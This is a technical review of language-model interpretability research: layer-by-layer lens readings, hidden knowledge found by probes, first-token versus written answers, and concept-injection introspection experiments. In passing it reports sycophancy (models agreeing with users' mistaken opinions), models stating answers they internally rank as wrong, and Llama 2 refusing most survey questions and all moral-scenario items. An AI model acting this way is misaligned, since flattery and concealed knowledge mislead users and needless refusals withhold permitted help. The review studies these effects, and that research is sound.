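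With correct examples, accuracy under the logit lens tended to rise with depth. With false examples, it rose similarly at first, then diverged and fell. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It averaged 47.7% after layer 16 and 37.4% at the output. Llama-2-7B was also more accurate at layer 19 than at its last layer on all 14 datasets.

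The paper conjectures that a model in this situation "knows" the right answer and says the wrong one, but its figures support a weaker claim. With correct examples, GPT-J scored 64.0% after layer 16 and 65.5% at the output. Its score with false examples was 28 points lower at the output, but it was already 16 points lower after layer 16. The late fall was also much smaller in two other models, from 44.6% to 42.0% in GPT-2 XL and from 46.1% to 45.2% in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

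The interventions make the GPT-J result more convincing. Zeroing only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while zeroing only the late MLPs left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues then used a toy task to select the five heads that attended most strongly to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Removing these heads reduced the gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9%, with little loss on correct examples. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. The late layers in GPT-J therefore turn some right answers into wrong ones, largely by copying labels from the prompt.

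Whether that counts as losing the truth depends partly on the task. A prompt that consistently swaps "positive" and "negative" could be read as defining a new code, in which case the late layers are following it. One test of a version of this idea used "A" and "B" as the labels in a sentiment task. The middle layers then did no better than chance, so the earlier layers' lead depends at least partly on the ordinary meaning of the label words.

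Some newer models produce an even sharper curve, though its meaning is less certain. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave eight examples with the same label, such as "cat", and then described a dog. Each model saw between 20 and 100 test items, and none got more than 12% right. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens put "dog" above "cat" on nearly all items at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

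But every scored prompt described a dog. If the readout at layers 9 to 11 favours "dog" over "cat" whatever the prompt describes, it will score 100% without distinguishing the two animals. Liu responds to concerns about lens bias by noting that the control prompts, which had balanced labels, used the same lens and the same target token. That helps rule out lens bias as the cause of a difference between the two conditions, but at these layers both scored near 100%, so there was no difference. The score on the control prompts then fell as well, to 49%. Showing that "cat" leads at the same layers on descriptions of cats would remove the doubt.

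Liu's interventions support a narrower claim about where the misleading labels take effect. Copying activations from matched control prompts into five layers of the Llama model recovered 89% of the difference in the probability of "dog". In another test, the examples had varied nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), and four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on that set and less than 0.2% on the right answer. Halawi and colleagues' explanation, that heads copy one false label, can't account for this because there was no single label to copy.

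The middle peak does not appear everywhere. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for it in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that invite sycophancy, or agreement with a user's mistaken opinion. It tracked how logit-lens readings differed between sycophantic and non-sycophantic cases. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the final layer, so the lens showed no sign of an answer that peaked early and was later overridden.

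### Facts a model can recall in one wording but not another

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied a more common cause of wrong answers than false examples. They wrote over 30,000 prompts that asked for facts in several wordings, and selected facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right in one wording and wrong in another. Given "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", the model answered "mathematics". Given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued "not clear from the provided biographical information".

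The researchers followed the first token of the correct answer through the 32 layers in both successful and failed prompts. For each type of fact, they found the layer before the output at which that token most often ranked first under the logit lens. Averaged over the types, the token ranked first at that layer in 78% of successful prompts and 31% of failed ones, and it was in the top five in 93% and 57%. So in most failures the correct answer never ranked first, and in the Barrow example its probability stayed low throughout. Only some failures followed the pattern that Halawi and colleagues describe, in which the correct token does as well as in a successful prompt until about layer 20 and then falls.

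The 78% figure also means that in roughly a fifth of the prompts the model answered correctly, the lens did not rank the correct token first even at the most favourable layer. A low reading on a prompt the model answered wrongly is therefore weak evidence that the model had not retrieved the fact.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) found a similar division in Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J by examining the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name, which comes earlier in the prompt than the position where the answer appears. In one group of wrong answers, the early and middle layers added little information about the true answer. Lost answers could occur only in the other group, where these layers added a good deal of information, as they did for correct answers, and the failure came later.

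The curve of the token the model writes can help reveal an error. Jiang and colleagues found that under the logit lens wrong words tended to emerge only in the last two layers, and a classifier trained on the curves from two lenses recognised hallucinations with 82% to 88% accuracy in four models. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found a much weaker connection in newer models. It used the tuned lens on five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo, and measured how strongly wrong answers correlated with the prediction settling at a later layer. The correlation was positive in 97% of the comparisons but below 0.3 in 80% of them, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. The two results don't contradict each other, because the classifier used the whole curve and the later study used only the depth at which the prediction settled,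 but late settling alone is a weak sign that an answer is wrong.

### Intermediate steps that are never written

A word can also be the most probable in the middle layers without ever being a candidate for the written answer. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for English words inside Llama-2 when both the prompt and the answer were in other languages. About 90% of the model's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the translation blank. The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probabilities of 花 and "flower" directly.

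The experiment used 353 translation prompts, 139 prompts that asked for a missing word, and 139 that asked the model to repeat a word, on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the model. On translation and missing words, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and declined, while the Chinese word's rose sharply over the last five layers. In the 80-layer version, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one on translation from about layer 41 to layer 70.

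Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent a concept, and that English words score highest there because they lie closest to it. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English first and then into Chinese. They measured how much of each vector pointed in directions that affect the token scores, and found that this stayed low until about layer 70, so the lens could not show most of the vector. The repetition task fits their explanation. When the model only had to copy a word, there was nothing to translate, yet English still rose before the prompt's own language in German, French and Russian. In Chinese, the two rose together. On either account, the fall of "flower" is not an error, because the model is putting the right concept into the right language.

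These readings cannot show whether later layers use the English-like vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that introduced the Jacobian lens, tested this kind of question by changing the model's internal vectors. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed the word "spider" at middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions at every position and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

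Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier (the median over trials) than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model works out the animal before the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda's partial replication on a Qwen model gave less clear evidence of a separate intermediate step.

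The same method extends the translation result by showing that a direction named after an English word affects the Chinese output. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered 大 ("big"), while the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger" at middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). The direction could still be one for the concept of bigness that happens to lie near the English word, as Wendler and colleagues proposed.

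Arithmetic is the clearest example of why an intermediate token should lose its lead. Opus 4.5 answers 49 when given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". In the lens, 21 reached the top rank first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the layers where these numbers appeared were the ones that mattered for the calculation. Someone tracking only 21 would see a confident prediction collapse shortly before the output, even though the model was calculating correctly.

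In other cases the model writes the word later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. A reading taken only at the start of the line would make "fight" look like a discarded answer.

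### Early guesses that later layers replace

In layers nearer the input, the top token is often a poor guess whatever the prompt. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to track the top token at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third at the output. The model ended on a different token in about 80% of those first-layer cases. The paper describes the common tokens as statistical guesses that the network makes before it has gathered enough context.

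The common tokens guessed in the early layers may reflect the tuned lens more than the network. When the lens can extract little from a vector, it defaults to the model's average output, which ranks a very common token first. The raw logit lens showed the opposite of the paper's pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers, but this probably means only that it could not decode those layers.

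Gupta and colleagues checked whether their lens was the cause. They first found that its average probability for each token closely matched the average at the final layer, but an uninformed lens would match too. For a better check, they retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the influence of the token "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This makes it less likely that "the" leads merely because it was so common in the lens's training, but it doesn't show that later layers use these early guesses. In either case, the model doesn't lose a correct answer when the guesses disappear.

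A default can also persist much deeper into the network. On multiple-choice questions, Pythia-6.9B moved the four option letters into the top ranks within the first half of its layers. After that, the leading letter kept switching, with some bias towards A. On film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, "positive" led on average until the last layer. An experiment without the lens supports the division into two phases. The researchers copied a vector from a film-review prompt into the same layer of a multiple-choice prompt. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative".

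The layer at which a word first becomes the top prediction also varies with the kind of word. Across 100,000 passages for each part of speech, words such as "the" became the top prediction at around layer 5 of Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. On factual questions answered correctly, one-token answers took about 15 layers in Pythia-6.9B (1,397 prompts). In three-token answers, the first token took about 27 layers, the second 20 and the third 12, presumably because each token makes the next easier to predict. A late rise may therefore reflect a long name or an uncommon word rather than uncertainty in the model.

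### Why the curve alone seldom settles the matter

Suppose Pythia-6.9B reads a favourable film review and answers "negative". Because "positive" is usually the more probable label until the end of the network, the plot will show the correct answer ahead for most layers and falling behind only at the end. If the model instead reads an unfavourable review and correctly answers "negative", the plot could look the same, except that the label ahead for most layers is now the wrong answer. A study that examined only the first kind of case would report that the model had the correct answer and then switched to the wrong one. Comparing items with different correct answers reveals the model's default towards "positive". Halawi and colleagues' scoring has much the same effect, because it is based on whether a label is more probable than usual.

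Looking only at questions the model got wrong creates a further bias. The correct token must finish below the top on these questions, so if it led at any earlier layer, it will appear to have fallen. If four options were ranked at random at each of ten independent layers, the correct one would lead at least once in 94% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰), even if the model knew nothing about the answer. Real layers build on one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the switching letters in Pythia show that the problem is real.

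*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) groups the four options in multiple-choice questions by their rank at the final layer, then averages the ranks within each group. This is a reasonable way to see when the final order emerges, but it guarantees that the curves separate by the end, however disordered they were before. To argue that a model had really reached the correct answer, one would want to know how often each wrong option ranks first at some layer and then drops, and whether the correct option does so more often.

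A late fall in a word's probability can also mean that the model is following an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a 28-layer model not to use a particular word and used the logit lens to track the word's probability, which stayed near zero until about layer 21. The probability then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it disobeyed. Without the instruction, the obeyed and disobeyed cases were indistinguishable. The curve for obedience has the same shape as the curve for a lost answer, and we can tell them apart only by the instruction in the prompt.

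A correct reading of what a layer contains doesn't show whether the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text or detect a switch to another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed its answers in the first two tasks. It named French as the language and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

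Conversely, Lincroft and colleagues warn that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. In another experiment, for example, Sonnet 4.5 continued 11 short passages with line breaks in about the right places, which requires some record of line length, yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, the numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

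## Final-layer probabilities compared with written answers

The network's last layer determines its probabilities for the next token, but a reader sees only the tokens drawn from them. The sampling gap (a shift in probability too small to show in the replies) and the wording gap (a full reply that contradicts its first token) both arise at this stage. Some researchers also claim that a model's activations contain facts that its final probabilities don't reveal, but this is harder to establish.

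### How many replies a small shift takes to detect

In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a planted concept raised the final probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Someone who sees only the replies has to estimate both rates by counting. The standard formula for the number of replies needed in each condition is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists (the test's power). The squared sum (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.001996 + 0.002991 = 0.004987, and the denominator is 0.001² = 0.000001. The result is about 39,000 replies per condition, of which roughly 78 would be "yes" in one condition and 117 in the other.

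With 1,000 replies per condition, the expected counts are two "yes" replies in one condition and three in the other. In about 41% of such experiments, the condition with the higher probability of "yes" would produce no more "yes" replies than the other. Separating 20% from 30%, the same ratio, takes only about 290 replies per condition, because the squared difference in the denominator of the sample-size formula is 10,000 times larger.

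A forward pass (one run of the network over the prompt) gives each probability directly, so two passes replace about 78,000 sampled replies. This removes the randomness of sampling, but both probabilities still depend on the exact wording of the prompt. A shift of a tenth of a percentage point might disappear under another wording, so a researcher still needs to test a range of prompts.

Token probabilities are harder to read directly in closed models. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark that asks models for the morals of fables, notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. That was enough for the benchmark's answer letters, but the list could omit an unlikely "yes". The probabilities can also vary when the same query is repeated. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), a score of 3 had a probability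 of 90% in one run and 82% in another. Those two replies were formatted slightly differently, but the probabilities sometimes changed even between identical replies.

Reading the probabilities directly shows better than the replies do whether the planted concept affected the output at all. But a user sees the replies, which are "no" at least 997 times in 1,000 whether or not a concept was planted.

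### First tokens and finished replies

*My Answer is C* compared first-token answers with written answers in six chat models from Meta and Mistral. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply, even if another token, such as "Sure", was more probable. The written answer was the option that a classifier identified in the completed reply. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two answers disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. The paper also tested the models on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions with known answers.

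| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy of full reply | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The full reply was more accurate than the final-layer probabilities for every model, so here it is the better measure of both correctness and what a user reads. The two methods can still disagree on many questions when their accuracies are similar. Mixtral's two scores differ by 0.4 points, but its answers differ on 9% of questions, so the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right must nearly balance.

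Refusals account for much of the disagreement on the survey questions. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time. It also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, though the first-token method still gave it a score there. Opening phrases and the format of the prompt also cause mismatches. Telling a model to start with a single letter usually reduced the disagreement, but a sample question ending in "Answer: C" made C the first-token answer about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% with the single-letter instruction.

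In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less when the researchers shuffled the options. Refusals may explain part of this, because a model that refuses regardless of the order counts as consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt. The two measures were about equally robust in a Mistral model, the only one whose first tokens matched its written answers.

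Later models still have the problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token on MMLU was an option letter in only 9.5% of cases. Picking the most probable of the four letters still gave 63.1% accuracy, so the letters' relative probabilities were informative even though the model was usually about to write something else. An option letter can also be misleading as a first token, as when "A" begins "A possible answer could be C".

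Their remedy is to start the model's reply with text ending in "my answer is:" and then read the next token. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of valid letters to 99.3% and its accuracy to 68.4%. It worked less well on Microsoft's Phi-4, which still put a valid letter first on only 41.2% of MMLU questions. In several comparisons the method scored higher than free replies interpreted by a second model. But it measures a reply that users wouldn't ordinarily receive, and it prevents the model from reasoning in writing before it answers.

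Rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to one doesn't solve this either. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 2%, 6%, 1% and 1%, rescaling turns B's 6% into 60%. That may look like confidence in B, although 90% of the probability is on other ways to begin the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that neither the original nor the rescaled figure is the probability of the final answer that a model gives after reasoning step by step.

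In an instruction-tuned model, the first token may have little to do with whether the answer is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* forced Gemma4-31B-it to begin its solutions to arithmetic problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens. Correctness was nearly the same for all 20, even though the model gives nearly all of its probability to the top-ranked token. In the base version, correctness fell from 70.0% with the top token to 55.3% with the twentieth.

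Choosing between first-token probabilities and generated answers as the measure can affect an experiment's conclusion as well as a test score. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) found that the two measures agreed in direction on all six comparisons of content but diverged on four of six comparisons of location.

Scoring full replies also introduces error, because the answer has to be extracted from the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three automatic extraction rules to the same 1,319 replies from Qwen3-8B, and measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. In *My Answer is C*, simple string matching identified the chosen option only 55% of the time, compared with 99% for the trained classifier.

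### Yes-or-no answers with a misplaced threshold

A one-word reply can match the first-token probabilities and still omit most of the information in them. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

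The researchers also looked at the margin, the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". Greedy decoding between these two tokens gives "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, and here it always was. But a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a larger margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 88.7% of the time (the area under the curve, or AUC; chance is 50%). Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.93, where "YES" is roughly 19 times as probable as "NO", raised accuracy to 81.0%. The researchers left out each of the 30 argument structures in turn, fitted the threshold on the other 29, and tested it on the one left out. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the margins back to around zero.

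A probe, here a linear classifier trained on the model's activations, reached an AUC of 96.4%. This was 7.6 points higher than the AUC from the final logits, but the gain was only 0.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the apparently hidden knowledge is already in the model's output but is obscured by a badly placed threshold. Some of it may not be knowledge of the logic, because a probe on runs without the premises still scored 81.7%. Many of the invalid conclusions must therefore have been recognisable as implausible on their own.

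The larger model's free replies were also less accurate (84.8%) than its margins with a fitted threshold (94.2%), partly because 113 of the 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". The margin predicts validity better than the written reply in both models, but users of the smaller model would still get "YES" every time.

A new threshold can't always correct the model's answers. When the researchers replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 3% for one order of the options. The margin ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, and changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

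### Facts that a probe ranks better than the output does

The best-developed case for knowledge beyond the final probabilities comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

K can use any score computed from the model. External scores use only output probabilities. They include the probability of writing the answer (the product of its tokens' probabilities), that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations produced by the question and the candidate answer. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if K is higher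 for an internal score than for every external one, though the researchers could test only these three external scores.

The study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each produced 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and one by greedy decoding. The researchers used a language model to judge which answers were correct, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The table shows Gemma's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

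| Candidate | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. Because K measures the order of the scores rather than the probe's confidence, its K is perfect even though "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

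The probe had the highest average K for all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. It beat the best external score by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one although the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2% if we count only questions where no sample was correct in any wording and the reference answer's probability was below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so an answer that never appeared probably had a probability below about 0.3%. Limited sampling does not fully explain the finding, because the probe ranked the answer first when the output probabilities did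 not.

The threshold explanation from Villuri and colleagues doesn't apply to this result. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change it. Their finding about visible text could matter more. When models wrote out conclusions, ten features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Their models often failed by writing fragments, which is less of a concern when the answers are short names. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text would show how much the visible text matters here.

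Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, so the probe missed a correct answer in nearly half of those cases. Its accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the missing reference answers to the samples, but a user would not have those answers. Here the probe predicts correctness better than the ordinary output probabilities, which describe what the model will write.

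Probes have this advantage only on some kinds of questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared probes with the answers that a Qwen and a Llama model chose. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probe was about 20 points more accurate. On several tests of science, medicine and social science, the difference was less than one point.

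Some of the larger gains may come from the labels used to train the probe. About half the questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, have "undetermined" as the right answer. Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on the benchmark's own answers can learn that "undetermined" is often correct, regardless of what the model has computed about the question.

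### Facts that another prompt can recover

If a model states a fact in response to a different prompt, that shows the model has the fact, without the need for a probe. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it after reading the passage that precedes it in the article. They count it as known if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly, two in each direction (for example, from the band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band).

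GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without written reasoning. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. The effect of reasoning is stronger evidence that models encode facts they fail to recall. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, compared with 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded.

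Sometimes the obstacle seems to be producing the first token of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplied that token after a model had failed to recall a fact. For answers of two or more tokens, this recovered about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also correct, and 27% to 34% of the others. The first token reveals part of the answer, which may explain many of the recoveries in the second group. The difference between the groups still suggests that the model could recall some of these facts once the answer had begun.

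Calderon and colleagues propose that the right context may often elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. This kind of hidden knowledge is more useful to users, who can change the prompt or let the model reason but usually can't train a probe.

### Asking for a judgment or measuring probabilities

A model's answer to a question about language can also differ from the probabilities it gives to the language itself. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate two methods of measurement with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The direct method compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The prompted method presents the phrase, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the answer.

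They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between plausible and implausible endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), and recognising grammatical sentences. For grammar, the direct method compared the probabilities of whole sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". On this task, the direct method nearly always matched or outperformed the three kinds of prompt. Agreement between the methods tended to weaken as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction.

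Hu and Levy also measured the prompted answers as token probabilities, for instance by comparing "Yes" with "No", so sampling and wording don't explain the difference they found. The two methods give the network different inputs, and a model that predicts a sentence well may still judge it poorly. A poor answer to a question about grammar is weak evidence that the model lacks the rule, but it does show what someone who asks that question will get. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes a similar comparison as a test of introspection and reports that the models fail it.

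Probability is also an imperfect measure of grammar, because a grammatical sentence can be improbable if its meaning is unusual. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that comparing the probabilities of two sentences is valid when their meanings are close enough, as in "has studied" and "have studied". *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than sentence probabilities did, but that the probabilities were better at distinguishing plausible from implausible sentences.

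## Experiments that inject a concept and ask the model whether it notices

In concept injection experiments, researchers add a vector for a known concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream and then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They know whether they added anything and which concept it was, so they can mark every written answer and every intermediate readout as right or wrong. This makes readouts easier to check than when a model gets a factual question wrong and a middle layer shows a high reading for the right answer, because researchers usually have no independent record of what the activations contained in that case.

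The researchers know what they did to the network, but that doesn't tell them whether the network detects the change as interference. Most of the dispute about these experiments is about whether it does.

### The first experiments, on Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether nine Claude models could notice a concept injected into their activations. Anthropic first published the results in October 2025. To make a concept vector, he recorded a model's activations on a prompt that contained the concept, such as a passage in capital letters, and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. When he added the vector at a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about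 20% of the time. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Lindsey wanted to rule out two easier ways for the model to answer correctly. First, a model injected with a "bread" vector tends to write about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own text. In the successful cases, however, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept. Second, a model asked what it is thinking about may begin "I am thinking about", and a "love" vector may then make "love" the most likely next word without the model recognizing anything unusual. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. There is no obvious reason for a "love" vector to make "yes" more likely, so he takes a correct "yes" as indirect evidence that the network represents something about its own state, though he did not look for that representation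 directly.

About four in five injections went unreported, and sampled replies can't show whether those injections left any trace. Some older Claude models did better in versions post-trained to avoid refusals, so the network may respond to an injection even when the model doesn't report it.

### Removing the concept before asking

The December 2025 blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (vgel.me) describes the first version of an experiment to detect such traces in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues later extended the experiment to nine concepts and 24 prompts.

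The design relies on the key–value cache. For every token, each attention head computes two vectors, a key and a value, which heads at later positions read. Programs store these vectors so that they needn't recompute them for each new token. The experiment has four steps:

1. Make a vector for each concept by contrasting the model's activations on a request to talk about that concept with its activations on a request to talk about anything.
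2. Add the vector at layers 21 to 42 of the 64 while the model processes a message that describes the experiment and a fixed, empty reply. The altered activations shape the keys and values in the cache.
3. Remove the vector, then add a second message that asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message.
4. Start the reply with "The answer is" and read the probability that "yes" comes next.

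The text is identical with and without injection, and the model writes nothing while the vector is active. Any difference in the final distribution must therefore come through the cache.

With the plainest prompt, injection raised P("yes") from 0.2% to 0.3%, the sampling gap described earlier. The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explained how information passes through the cache and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection raised P("yes") from 0.8% to 39.9%, averaged over the nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

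The figures for a single "cat" vector in the vgel.me post suggest that the document did something more ordinary than teach the model how to look inside itself. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds equal the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" when those two tokens hold all the probability.

| First message | P("yes") without injection | P("yes") with injection | Change in log-odds |
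|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| With the document | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| With the document, but a false statement of where the injection was | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| With meaningless filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

The injection covers the whole first message, so a longer message contains more altered positions. With the filler, the probability of "yes" reaches only 4.2%, but the injection shifts the log-odds as much as it does with the document. The document's starting point is about 3.6 logits higher, which brings the injected run close to 50%, where a given shift in log-odds changes the probability most. On these figures, much of the document's apparent benefit comes from its length and from a general readiness to answer "yes". The wording still matters, since the false statement about the location cut the effect by more than half.

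The 24 prompts combined four descriptions of the intervention with six document options, one of which was no document. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of P("yes") with injection and P("no") without it, so guessing scores 50%. The plainest prompt scored 50.1%, and adding the explanatory document raised this to about 70%. A vaguer question, asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", scored 68% without a document and 84% with filler text.

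Two results fit poorly with the idea that the model reports specifically on its activations. With the explanatory document, a description falsely claiming that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights scored 84%, better than the true description. When a poetic text about attention and memory replaced that document, the true description gave a P("yes") of 47% without injection, and injection lowered it.

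### Readings at each layer

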